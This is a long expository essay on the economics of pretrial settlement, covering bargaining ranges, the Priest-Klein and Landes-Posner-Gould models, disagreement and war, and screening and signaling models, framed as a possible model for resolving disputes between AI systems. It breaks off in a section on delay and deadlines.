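# Pretrial settlement as a model for resolving disputes between AI systems

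## How lawsuits settle before trial

A pretrial settlement is an agreement that ends a lawsuit before a court decides it. Usually the defendant pays a sum of money and the plaintiff gives up the claim. In the United States, far more civil cases end this way than by trial, and since the early 1970s economists and lawyers have tried to explain why most opponents settle and some do not. They start from the idea that two sides who can both roughly predict a court's decision have little reason to pay for a trial. Political scientists apply the same argument to war, and it raises the question of whether AI systems in conflict could accept a predicted verdict instead of fighting.

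### The parties and the stages of a case

A civil lawsuit begins when a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant and asks a court for a remedy, most often money. The defendant may immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the complaint, even if true, describes no legal wrong. If the case survives, American procedure moves on to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. A case that is still unresolved then goes to trial before a judge or jury. The parties can settle at any of these points.

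Lawsuits involve lawyers and expert witnesses as well as a plaintiff and a defendant, but almost all economic models of settlement include only the plaintiff and the defendant, according to Daughety's (1997) survey, *Settlement*. Economists also commonly assume that the court will find the truth if the case goes to trial. To bargain, the plaintiff makes a demand or the defendant makes an offer, which the other side accepts, refuses or counters.

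In these models a settlement is a transfer, so the plaintiff receives whatever the defendant pays. Neither side gets back the costs of a trial, which include lawyers' and experts' fees and the labour of preparing and presenting the case. Only the costs the parties can still avoid should affect bargaining, because money already spent is gone however the case ends. Daughety notes that as a trial goes on, the avoidable costs shrink, and so does the reason to settle.

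### The bargaining range

Suppose a plaintiff claims 100. Both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning at trial. A trial would cost each side 10, and under the usual American rule, each pays its own costs whoever wins.

If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff ends up with 90 after a win and loses 10 after a defeat. The plaintiff's average gain, weighted by the odds, is 40 − 10 = 30, so the plaintiff should accept any settlement above 30. The defendant would pay 110 after losing and 10 after winning, an average of 40 + 10 = 50, and should therefore agree to pay any amount below 50. Both sides do better by settling for an amount between 30 and 50, called the bargaining range, than by going to trial.

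The range is 20 wide because the two sides would together spend 20 on the trial. Changing the odds moves the range, so with a 70% chance of winning it would run from 60 to 80. Lower trial costs narrow it, so with the original odds and costs of only 2 a side it would run from 38 to 42. Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that if generative AI makes trial work cheaper, litigants will have less reason to settle, all else equal, because they will save less by avoiding trial.

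Settlement costs and risk aversion change these numbers but not the basic idea. If negotiating and drafting the agreement costs each side 2, the plaintiff needs at least 32 and the defendant will pay at most 48, which narrows the range of possible settlements. Risk aversion widens the range, because a plaintiff who can't afford to gamble between winning 90 and losing 10 would accept somewhat less than 30, and a risk-averse defendant would pay somewhat more than 50.

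A weak claim may not be worth taking to trial. If a plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning 100 and a trial costs them 10, going to trial is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to them, and a defendant who knows this can ignore the threat to go to court. Many models assume the claim is strong enough to make the threat believable.

Where the settlement falls between 30 and 50 depends on how the two sides bargain. If the defendant can make one final offer and then walk away, a sum just above 30 should be enough. If the plaintiff can make one final demand, it can be just below 50. Both sides have an interest in avoiding trial, but their interests conflict over the amount.

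### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The standard phrase for this kind of negotiation comes from *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), an article about divorce. Estimates at the time suggested that probably fewer than 10% of American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. In the rest, judges mostly approved whatever the couple had agreed. One Connecticut study found that the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes.

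Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that the law mattered a good deal to these couples. Each spouse bargained based on what they expected a judge to order if the talks failed, and that expectation gave each of them "bargaining chips". In their example, the law always gives mothers custody and gives fathers two weekends a month. A father who wants more time with his children has to offer something for it, perhaps a larger share of the property.

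In the running case, if a legislature raised the damages for this kind of claim from 100 to 200, the bargaining range would move from 30–50 to 70–90, and settlement payments would rise even if no judge heard a case.

Mnookin and Kornhauser treated the law as only one of five influences on a bargain: what the parties want, what the law would award them, how uncertain that award is (together with how the parties feel about risk), what the process costs and who can bear it, and strategic behaviour. The running case covers the second and parts of the third and fourth. It does not account for a spouse who would spend everything on a hopeless custody fight to punish the other, a possibility their article takes seriously. Mnookin and Kornhauser also did not believe that any theory of bargaining then available could predict with confidence how a change in the rules would change the outcome.

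Mnookin and Kornhauser also noticed that divorcing parents looked for terms that would hold without a court's help, even though courts could enforce their agreements, because suing over a broken promise is slow and expensive. Parents often prefer monthly support payments to a single lump sum, partly because a father who pays monthly can stop if the mother blocks his visits, and she can make visits difficult if he stops paying. Courts in most states did not accept either tactic as a defence, but the threat could work faster and more cheaply than a lawsuit. Mnookin and Kornhauser took from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that people who do not trust each other can break a large exchange into small steps, so that neither ever has much to lose at once.

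### The puzzle of trials, and of wars

If both sides agree on the odds and a trial costs anything, a bargaining range exists. In the running case, a trial uses up 20 that the parties could have divided between them. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) call settlement between parties with the same expectations "inevitable" in the basic model, which goes back to work by William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould in the 1970s. This raises the question of why anyone goes to trial.

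The basic model assumes that the parties will settle whenever some sum would suit both sides. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) accept that a case must go to trial when no such sum exists, but they point out that it is much less obvious that the parties will settle when one does. The parties still have to find that sum and agree on it.

War poses the same puzzle, and Fearon (1995) models it with the same algebra in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. State A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and state B prefers to let A have any share below p + cB, so the range of shares that both prefer to war is as wide as the sum of the costs. With p at 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5, which is the running case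 divided by 100. Fearon treats war as a costly lottery, a gamble with known odds in which both sides lose something by taking part, and asks what stops them from agreeing beforehand on terms that would avoid those losses. Powell (2006) calls this the "inefficiency puzzle" of war. Whether a verdict could replace the war is a further question, since the loser in court usually cannot reject the judgment and keep fighting.

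### How cases really end

According to Shavell (2026), about 90% of cases in American state courts and over 99% of cases in federal courts end without a trial. These figures are not settlement rates, though scholars have read them that way. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose article on which disputes reach trial is among the most cited in law and economics, took a trial rate of about 1% to mean that 99% of cases settled.

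A lawsuit can end without a trial or a settlement. Plaintiffs drop cases, judges dismiss them or transfer them to other courts, and many end on motions, such as a motion for summary judgment. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. They rely on counts from Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers's *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (2009) and Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman's *Settlement Around the World* (2022), which covers the largest economies. Outside the United States, the rate is often 20% or lower.

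The American figure varies a good deal with the kind of case. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses unusually good data, because New York requires lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to file a statement of how each case ended and for how much. In the statements from 2004 to 2013, 84% of cases settled and very few ended on a motion.

Settlements are also hard to count. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, agree that most civil cases settle, but they had to define a settlement themselves, as a resolution by the parties, and train machine-learning models to find such resolutions in federal court records. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, object to the simple contrast between settlement and trial, since two sides can, for instance, agree on the damages and leave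 only the question of fault to the court. Disputes that end before anyone files a complaint don't appear in court records.

The lower figure matters for the puzzle. If 99% of cases settled, the basic model would be nearly right and trials would be rare exceptions. At two-thirds, a large minority of cases end without a deal. In some of these, the plaintiff abandoned the claim. In others, a judge decided the case on summary judgment, which is also a failure to settle, though cheaper than a trial. Such rulings can also help parties settle at other stages of the process. *The Visible Trial*, a study of what judges do before trial, presents litigation as mainly a way of educating the parties, because each ruling gives both sides a better idea of how their case would fare.

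Settlement rates abroad are even harder to explain with the basic model. Chang and Hubbard compare Taiwan, where fewer than 25% of cases settle, with the American federal courts, where more than 60% do. The algebra of the running case includes nothing specific to America. But litigants in Taiwan have lawyers much less often, and Taiwanese procedure has no broad discovery. Either difference might explain some of the gap. The high American rate therefore probably depends a good deal on American institutions, and it can't be taken as the rate at which rational opponents would settle anywhere.

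### Three explanations and their remedies

Which institutions would help depends on why bargaining fails, and here scholars disagree.

One view is that cases fail to settle because the two sides forecast the outcome differently. If each side overrates its chances, the least the plaintiff will accept rises and the most the defendant will pay falls. Once the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, no sum will satisfy both. On this view, the remedy is a better forecast that both sides believe. Chang and Hubbard suggest adopting procedures that correct for optimism and making the law more predictable, which would leave less room for it. Lawyers may already help, since people acting for someone else seem less prone to this bias than people acting for themselves.

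Most of the modern literature instead attributes trials to one side's private information. A defendant knows how careless it was and the plaintiff does not, so the plaintiff cannot tell a fair offer from a low one and will sometimes risk a trial. The obvious remedy is disclosure, which the American federal courts have pursued through broad discovery since 1938. A forecast that draws only on what both sides already know would help much less, because it would leave out the private information.

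Other obstacles would remain even if both sides knew everything. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, mention intransigence, since some people value having their day in court. For states, Fearon stresses the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He also accepts, with less conviction, that a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, may be an obstacle. Forecasts and disclosure are not enough to overcome these obstacles. The parties need a way to make promises binding, or something else to trade, such as a side-payment to whoever gives up an indivisible prize.

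## The view that trials come from conflicting forecasts

The oldest economic explanation of trials is that the plaintiff and the defendant expect different outcomes in court. If they disagree enough about the odds, no settlement will suit them both, even if neither is keeping secrets, acting out of spite or negotiating in bad faith.

### The Landes-Posner-Gould condition

Call the damages J. The plaintiff puts the chance that the plaintiff wins at Pp, and the defendant puts the chance of that same event at Pd. A trial would cost them Cp and Cd, and a settlement would cost them Sp and Sd. The plaintiff will accept no less than Pp × J − Cp + Sp, and the defendant will pay no more than Pd × J + Cd − Sd. If the first sum is larger than the second, no settlement can satisfy both. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, this happens when

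Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

Economists call this the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, after the three scholars who developed the basic model. The left side is the difference between the two forecasts, and the right side is the cost a settlement would save, as a share of the stakes.

In the running case, the claim is 100, settling is free, and avoiding trial saves each side 10. The parties therefore go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose the plaintiff puts that chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 45%. The plaintiff wants at least 70 − 10 = 60, and the defendant will pay at most 45 + 10 = 55, so there is no bargaining range. If the plaintiff's estimate were 60%, the plaintiff would accept 50, and the parties could settle for any sum between 50 and 55.

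The condition depends on how much the two sides disagree, not on how wrong they are. The true chance in the running case is 40%. If the two sides estimate 80% and 75%, both are badly wrong, but they can still settle for anything between 70 and 85. A defendant who estimates 45% is nearly right, and slightly pessimistic, but still ends up in court against a plaintiff who estimates 70%.

Larger stakes make the condition easier to meet. If the claim were worth 1,000 and trial costs stayed the same, a gap of just over 2 points would be enough to cause a trial. Settlement costs also lower the threshold, from 20 points to 16 in the running case if settling costs each side 2.

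The basic model also assumes that the parties settle whenever the condition is not met. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in many bargaining situations no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides, unless outside money is available. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, point out that the theorem covers parties whose valuations are unrelated, whereas two estimates of the same lawsuit tend to be correlated. McAfee and Reny showed in 1992 that a procedure can guarantee such deals when valuations are correlated, although it may need a third party who breaks even on average.

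### The Priest-Klein model

Landes, Posner and Gould took the two estimates as given. In 1984, Priest and Klein proposed an account of where they come from.

The model places every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence case, for example, the less care the defendant took, the further right the case lies. The plaintiff wins every case to the right of a point called the decision standard and loses every case to the left of it, so the court's decision involves no chance. All the uncertainty comes from the parties, who know where the standard is but not exactly where their case lies.

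Each side therefore separately estimates the case's position. Its estimate equals the true position plus an error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for both sides. Each side knows its estimate may be off, so it calculates how much of the bell curve around that estimate falls to the right of the standard. That share is its forecast of the plaintiff's chance of winning.

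In Klerman and Lee's example, the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard. Half of the bell curve lies to the right of the standard, so the plaintiff's forecast is 50%. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation further left, so only 16% of the curve lies to the right of the standard, and the defendant's forecast is 34 points lower than the plaintiff's. In the running case, the plaintiff would want at least 40 and the defendant would pay at most 26, so they would go to trial.

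If both estimates move two standard deviations to the left, the plaintiff's forecast falls to 2.2% and the defendant's to 0.1%. The estimates are as far apart on the line as before, but the forecasts differ by only about 2 points, so the case settles. (A plaintiff with a 2.2% chance might not have a believable threat to sue, but Priest and Klein assume that every plaintiff does.) The case also settles if the estimates are far to the right, where both sides are nearly certain that the plaintiff will win.

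Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial, though even most of these settle. If a case is exactly on the standard, each side's forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. With the costs of the running case, the plaintiff's forecast exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 points 32% of the time, and the case goes to trial. The other 68% of the time, the case settles because the forecasts are close enough or the plaintiff's is lower than the defendant's. For a case two standard deviations from the standard, the chance of trial is about 9%.

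### Why plaintiffs should win about half of trials

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs will win close to 50% of trials if both sides have equal stakes and forecast well. Suppose defendants would win 80% of disputes if all of them went to court. Most of those disputes lie well to the defendant's side of the standard, and the parties settle them. As forecasting errors shrink, the cases that still go to trial lie closer to the standard, with about as many on each side.

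Priest and Klein supported this with graphs and simulations, but a proof took more than thirty years to appear. In their proof, Lee and Klerman measure each case's distance from the standard in units of the parties' typical error. The chance of trial depends only on this distance and is the same on both sides of the standard. To get the plaintiff's win rate, they multiply the chance of trial at each point by the density of disputes there, add up the results to the right of the standard, and divide by the total for the whole line. When errors are tiny, the cases likely to go to trial are all so close to the standard that the density of disputes is practically constant among them. The density then cancels out of the fraction, and the win rate is one half because the chance of trial is the same on both sides.

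The proof works for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero, whether or not the parties know that distribution and take it into account. But it describes a limit that no court can reach, because parties who made no errors would never go to trial. Because the American settlement rate is around two-thirds, Klerman and Lee conclude that real forecasts are too inaccurate for the limit to be a good guide. Most studies of actual trials find win rates other than 50%.

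A weaker version of the prediction is that settlement moves the win rate towards 50% without necessarily bringing it there. Lee and Klerman show that this is true when errors are small enough. When errors are larger, whether it holds depends on how disputes are spread along the line, and a bell curve is one of the shapes for which it always does.

Priest and Klein also concluded that researchers can learn nothing about the law from plaintiffs' win rate at trial. If a legislature moved the standard in plaintiffs' favour, the cases close to the new standard would go to trial, and plaintiffs would again win about half. Klerman and Lee reject this conclusion when the errors in the parties' forecasts are realistic, because settlement then filters cases only partly and the win rate reflects some of the change in the law. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's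 Win Rate*, thinks they are too optimistic, because the conditions they need are hard to check.

Gelbach also proves that any win rate is possible under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, even if both sides' beliefs are highly accurate and follow the same distribution. If stakes and costs can vary from case to case, a generalised Priest-Klein model can reproduce the trial and win rates of any other litigation model, including those built on private information. Checking whether the win rate is 50% would therefore be a weak test of the forecasting view.

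### Unequal stakes

The 50% prediction assumes that the defendant loses exactly what the plaintiff gains, which often isn't true. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose its reputation and face further claims. A patent holder that sues one infringer risks a ruling that the patent is invalid, which would end its claims against all other infringers.

Suppose losing the running example would cost the defendant 200, while the plaintiff would gain only 100 by winning. The defendant will now pay up to 200 × Pd + 10 to settle. Even a plaintiff who is certain of winning would accept 90, so the case can reach trial only if the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance of winning below 40%. Defendants who think they will probably lose pay to avoid the verdict, and those who go to court tend to have good cases, so plaintiffs win less than half of trials.

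If the plaintiff has more at stake, the plaintiff's win rate rises above half, sometimes far above. Suppose the plaintiff would gain 200 from a victory, the defendant would lose 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. If both are certain that the plaintiff will win, the plaintiff wants at least 190 to settle and the defendant will pay at most 110. They go to trial because the verdict is worth more to the plaintiff than the defendant would lose, so a better forecast can't settle the case. Lee and Klerman prove that once the imbalance is this large, the plaintiff's win rate approaches 100% as forecasting errors shrink.

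### The remedy: a shared forecast

On this view, when the stakes are equal, the remedy is a forecast that both sides accept. If both sides in the running example came to believe that the plaintiff had a 40% chance of winning, the settlement range of 30 to 50 would reappear.

Sharing a forecast matters more for avoiding trial than making it precise. In the Priest-Klein model, the two sides make separate errors. If each side hires a better forecaster of its own, fewer cases go to trial overall, but a case exactly on the standard still has a 32% chance of trial, however small the errors become. If both sides rely on the same forecaster, their errors are identical, so their forecasts agree even if they are poor. Accuracy still matters, because with a poor forecast the sides would settle for the wrong amount, and the side it disfavoured would have good reason to reject it.

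Also, the forecast only has to bring the gap below the threshold, which is easier when trials are expensive. If a trial cost each side only 2, the parties would have to agree to within 4 points.

### The objection from rational disagreement

Many theorists doubt that two sides would still have different forecasts after discussing them. If a plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70% and a competent opponent puts it at 45%, the opponent probably knows of some weakness in the case. A plaintiff who learns of the opponent's forecast should therefore lower their own, and the defendant should raise theirs by the same reasoning.

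*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) put this argument in mathematical form. A prior is the probability a person assigns to an event before receiving any special information, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

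His illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same beliefs about the coin, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and doesn't know how many the other made, they may have to exchange revised estimates repeatedly, but Aumann's result implies that the process ends in agreement.

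The theorem requires the two estimates to be common knowledge, and two people can know each other's estimates without meeting that condition. Aumann gives an example in which one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. They can keep disagreeing because the second person isn't sure that the first knows the second's estimate. The proof also relies on assumptions that Aumann left unstated. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists several, including that it is common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior and that each revises beliefs by the standard rule of probability.

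Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use this reasoning to challenge a popular explanation of war, that two states fight because each expects to do well. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If either refuses, nothing happens.

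A player who thinks only about their own die will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse to play with one. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s. A 5 can now only tie or lose, so both players refuse to play with a 5 too. If both hold a 6, they will tie and still pay the fee, so neither player should agree to play with any number.

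Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two states with a common prior. They assume that either state can choose a negotiated settlement, so war happens only if both stand firm. Under these conditions, mutual optimism never leads rational states to fight. If both could see war coming and had a "hot line", at least one would want to call with an offer that the other would accept. The result holds even for leaders who sometimes ignore bad news. If the argument carries over to lawsuits, the parties in the running case should never stay at 70% and 45%.

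### The reply from bargaining

Slantchev and Tarar (2011) argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this proof gets peace from the wrong assumption, which is that one state can impose a settlement on another that would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which war is worth 1/4 to each state and the available settlement gives one state 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second state would do better by fighting, but the first chooses the settlement and the war doesn't happen. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so information can't be what prevents the war.

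Litigation is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model than to the dice game. Alice can decline the bet and lose nothing, but a defendant can avoid a trial only by offering enough to satisfy the plaintiff.

Their second argument concerns honesty. In a bet, a player with a strong hand wants to look weak so that the other will play, but agreeing to play reveals that strength. In a crisis, a weak state gains by looking strong, because it may get better terms. A defendant who privately fears losing likewise gains by telling the plaintiff that the claim has a 45% chance of success. The plaintiff has little reason to believe the number, since confident and worried defendants would both give it. The estimates therefore never become common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. Defending the Priest-Klein model, Lee and Klerman similarly note that it is unclear whether any procedure would lead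 both sides to reveal their estimates truthfully.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism leads to war through the actions states take in response to it. A state that thinks its opponent is probably weak makes a low offer, and a strong opponent rejects it. A state that wants to prove its strength may have to take steps that risk war, because a weak state would be afraid to copy them.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that only one state in Slantchev and Tarar's main model has private information, so the optimism in it isn't mutual. They define mutual optimism in bargaining as an empty bargaining range, which is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition applied to war. They then study models in which both states have private information and either can start a war. Some wars in these models happen without mutual optimism, and in some of the models mutually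 optimistic states stay at peace.

Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about whether Aumann's theorem rules out conflict, because opponents who gain by bluffing can't simply compare estimates. But their defence also changes the forecasting view. In their version, the two sides' forecasts conflict because each side has private information that the other can't verify.

### The case for different priors

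Conflicting forecasts can explain trials without private information if the two sides start from different priors. Two lawyers may read the same file and precedents and still disagree because they began with different beliefs about how courts treat such cases. Lee and Klerman show that the Priest-Klein model can be read this way, with each side knowing exactly what the other believes. Most of the mathematics stays the same, and Aumann's objection no longer applies.

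The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each person may believe that the other's reasoning is systematically biased, for example by a tendency to disregard unpleasant information. A plaintiff who thinks this about the defendant's lawyer has a reason to stay close to 70%.

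It may be impossible to tell different priors from flawed reasoning by watching what people do. Fey and Ramsay prove that for every game between rational players with different priors, there is an equivalent game between players who share a prior but process information imperfectly. They consider the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste.

The remedy depends on why the two sides disagree. If they have different information, an honest exchange would bring their forecasts into agreement. If they have different priors, talking won't help, because each already knows what the other thinks and isn't persuaded. They would need new evidence that both accept, such as a forecast from someone whose record of predicting similar cases they can both check. In the running case, that forecast would only have to bring the two estimates 5 points closer.

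## The view that trials come from private information

If one side knows something the other doesn't, the two can end up in court even when they start from the same prior and reason without error. In models built on this idea, neither side is too optimistic. The uninformed side risks a trial because doing so gives it the best average outcome.

Settlement can fail when one side of a lawsuit knows something the other doesn't. If both sides are equally uncertain, they put the same value on the gamble of a trial and settle, as in the basic model. Daughety illustrates the difference with a poker comparison from the economist John Roberts. If the dealer puts some cards face down and nobody may look at them, all the players are equally ignorant. If each player may look at their own face-down cards, each knows something the others have to guess.

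### Why an informed side can't simply say what it knows

Suppose the defendant in the running case knows exactly how careless it was, and therefore knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning. The plaintiff knows only that this chance lies between 20% and 60%, with every value equally likely, so the plaintiff's best estimate is the average, 40%. The claim is still worth 100, and a trial still costs each side 10.

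A defendant who knows the chance of losing is 20% expects a trial to cost 20 + 10 = 30, and would willingly say so and settle for 30. But a defendant who knows the chance is 60% expects a trial to cost 70 and would save 40 by making the same claim, so the plaintiff ignores it.

According to Daughety and Reinganum, private information leads to trials when it matters to the outcome, the other side can't easily check it, and whoever has it gains by hiding or misreporting it. The argument depends on the usual assumption that the court will find the truth. Otherwise, a defendant that knew it had been careful would have no reason to expect a better verdict than the plaintiff expects.

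### Screening: the uninformed side makes the demand

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) presents a model in which the uninformed side makes one final proposal, which the informed side accepts or refuses. In the running case, the plaintiff names a sum, and if the defendant refuses it, the case goes to trial.

A defendant will pay any sum up to what it expects to lose in court, which is the expected judgment plus 10. If the plaintiff demands 50, defendants who know their chance of losing is 40% or more accept, because a trial would cost them at least 50. The others refuse, so half the cases go to trial.

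The plaintiff could avoid every trial by demanding 30, which even the defendant with the best case would pay. If the plaintiff demands 50 instead, half of the defendants would pay. The rest would go to trial, where their chances of losing average 30%, so the plaintiff would net an average of 30 − 10 = 20 from them. The average of 50 and 20 is 35, which is more than 30, so the plaintiff prefers to demand 50 and risk a trial.

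The plaintiff does best by demanding 50. If the plaintiff raises a demand by 1, everyone who still accepts pays 1 more, but the defendants who were only just willing to accept now refuse. Each refusal costs the plaintiff 20, because it replaces a settlement 10 above the expected judgment with a trial worth 10 below it. At a demand of 50, the defendants who accept are those whose chances of losing are between 40% and 60%, a range of 20 percentage points, and a rise of 1 drives away those in a band 1 point wide. The gain is 20 × 1 and the loss is 1 × 20, so the two cancel out. The plaintiff would gain by raising any demand below 50 or lowering any demand above it.

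The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the expected judgment is equally likely to be anywhere between L and H, and the two sides' trial costs add up to C, defendants whose expected judgment is below H − C refuse, and the share of cases that go to trial is

1 − C / (H − L)

In the running case, the share of cases that go to trial is 1 − 20/40, or 50%. If the claim doubles to 200, the expected judgment ranges from 40 to 120, the plaintiff demands 110, and 75% of cases go to trial. If the claim stays at 100 but a trial costs each side 15, the plaintiff demands 45 and only 25% go to trial. If a trial costs each side 20, total costs equal the spread of expected judgments, and the plaintiff does best with a demand that every defendant accepts.

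Higher stakes and lower costs also lead to more trials in the Landes-Posner-Gould model, but there trials happen because no sum is acceptable to both sides. In this example, every defendant would accept a settlement of 30, and the plaintiff would do no worse by taking it than by trying every case. The parties don't settle at 30 because the plaintiff can do better by asking for more.

Better forecasting from the same evidence wouldn't help either. Each defendant's estimate is already exactly right, and the plaintiff's 40% is calibrated, since plaintiffs would win 40% of these cases if all went to trial. A forecaster who knew only what the plaintiff knows would also estimate 40%, so the plaintiff would still demand 50.

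Defendants with bad cases benefit from the plaintiff's ignorance. A defendant who knows the chance of losing is 60% pays 50 to settle, but a plaintiff who also knew this could have demanded 70. Economists call this saving of 20 an information rent, and it gives such defendants a reason not to reveal what they know. The defendants who go to trial are those with the best cases.

### Signaling: the informed side makes the demand

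Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published the other standard model in 1986. In it, the informed side makes the final proposal, and the other side tries to work out from the proposal what its opponent knows.

Suppose the plaintiff knows the expected judgment, perhaps because only the plaintiff knows how large the losses are. The defendant knows only that the expected judgment lies between 20 and 60. If the defendant knew the true figure, the plaintiff could demand that figure plus the defendant's trial cost of 10. Honest demands would therefore range from 30 to 70.

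If the defendant accepted all of these demands, every plaintiff would ask for 70, including those with claims worth 20. The defendant would then pay 70 for claims that would cost 50 on average to fight. The defendant therefore has to refuse some demands at random, and higher demands more often. A fixed ceiling wouldn't solve the problem, because plaintiffs with weak claims would all ask for the ceiling.

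This discourages bluffing because a refusal hurts a weak plaintiff more. After paying trial costs, a plaintiff with an expected judgment of 20 would get 10, while one with an expected judgment of 60 would get 50.

To find how often the defendant must refuse, let x be the plaintiff's expected judgment, s the demand and r(s) the probability of refusal. The plaintiff expects to receive

(1 − r(s)) × s + r(s) × (x − 10)

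Raising the demand slightly brings in more if the defendant accepts, which happens with probability 1 − r(s). It also raises the probability of refusal, at a rate written r′(s), and each refusal costs the plaintiff the difference between the demand and the value of a trial, s − (x − 10). An honest demand is best for the plaintiff only if this gain and loss are equal when s = x + 10. At that point the difference is 20, the total cost of a trial, so

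1 − r(s) = 20 × r′(s)

The defendant never refuses a demand of 30, which reveals the weakest possible claim. Starting from r(30) = 0, the solution is

r(s) = 1 − exp(−(s − 30) / 20)

In general, the probability of refusal is 1 − exp(−(demand − lowest demand) / total trial costs). Here, raising the demand by 1 reduces the probability of acceptance by about 5% of its previous value. The defendant refuses 39% of demands for 40, 63% of demands for 50 and 86% of demands for 70.

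With these odds, a plaintiff whose claim is worth 20 does best by being honest, which gets 30, compared with about 25 from demanding 50 and about 18 from demanding 70. A plaintiff whose claim is worth 60 also does best with the honest demand of 70, which gets about 53, compared with 50 from demanding 50.

The defendant refuses even demands it knows to be honest. An honest demand equals what the defendant would lose in court, so refusing costs it nothing on average. If it stopped refusing, plaintiffs would start to bluff.

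In this example, about 57% of cases go to trial. The rate rises to 75% if the stakes double, and falls to 45% if a trial costs each side 15. Trials are more common here than when the uninformed side makes the demand, but that isn't always so. In an example from Daughety, damages are 25 or 75 with equal probability, the defendant is certain to lose, and the other numbers match the running case. Half the cases go to trial if the uninformed defendant makes the offer, compared with 36% if the informed plaintiff makes the demand.

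The informed side, here the plaintiff, bears the loss from the other side's mistrust. If the defendant knew what each claim was worth, plaintiffs would collect 50 on average. Because it doesn't, they end up with about 39. The defendant loses 50 on average either way.

These numbers depend on which solution of the model one accepts. Signaling models usually have several, including some in which different kinds of plaintiff all make the same demand. Economists select the solution in which the demand reveals the kind of plaintiff by adding assumptions about what a rational defendant would infer from an unexpected demand.

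### Whether the plaintiff would really sue

Both models assume that the plaintiff goes to trial after a refusal. Barry Nalebuff questioned this in 1987. He argued that when the plaintiff makes the demand without knowing the facts, the defendants who refuse are those with the best cases, so a claim that looked worth pursuing before the bargaining may no longer look worth pursuing after a refusal.

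In the running case, the plaintiff's threat to go to trial remains credible after a refusal. Defendants who refuse to pay 50 have an average 30% chance of losing, so a trial is still worth 20 to the plaintiff. But suppose the chances of losing range from 0 to 40% and a trial costs each side 12. If the plaintiff were bound to go to trial after a refusal, the best demand would be 28, and defendants with less than a 16% chance of losing would refuse it. Their average chance of losing is 8%, so a trial against them would be worth 8 − 12 = −4 to the plaintiff. The plaintiff would rather drop the case, and defendants who realise this won't pay 28.

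Nalebuff found, as Daughety explains, that the plaintiff has to ask for more rather than less. The higher demand leads some defendants with weaker cases to refuse as well, which makes it worth taking everyone who refuses to court. In this example, the demand rises to 36. Defendants with up to a 24% chance of losing refuse it, and their average chance of 12% is just high enough for the plaintiff to cover the costs of trial. The share of cases that go to trial rises from 40% to 60%.

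The effect of trial costs also reverses, because higher costs encourage settlement only while the plaintiff's threat to sue is believable. If a trial cost each side 14 instead of 12, the plaintiff would need an even weaker group of defendants to justify suing, and 70% of cases would go to trial.

### Delay and the deadline

A plaintiff whose demand is refused also has a reason to make a lower one. Suppose the plaintiff in the running case demands 50 months before the trial, and only defendants with chances below 40% refuse. The plaintiff now knows that the chance is between 20% and 40%, and the best new demand is 30, which all defendants in that range would accept. But defendants can foresee the lower demand, so none of them would pay 50 unless there were no time left for another demand.

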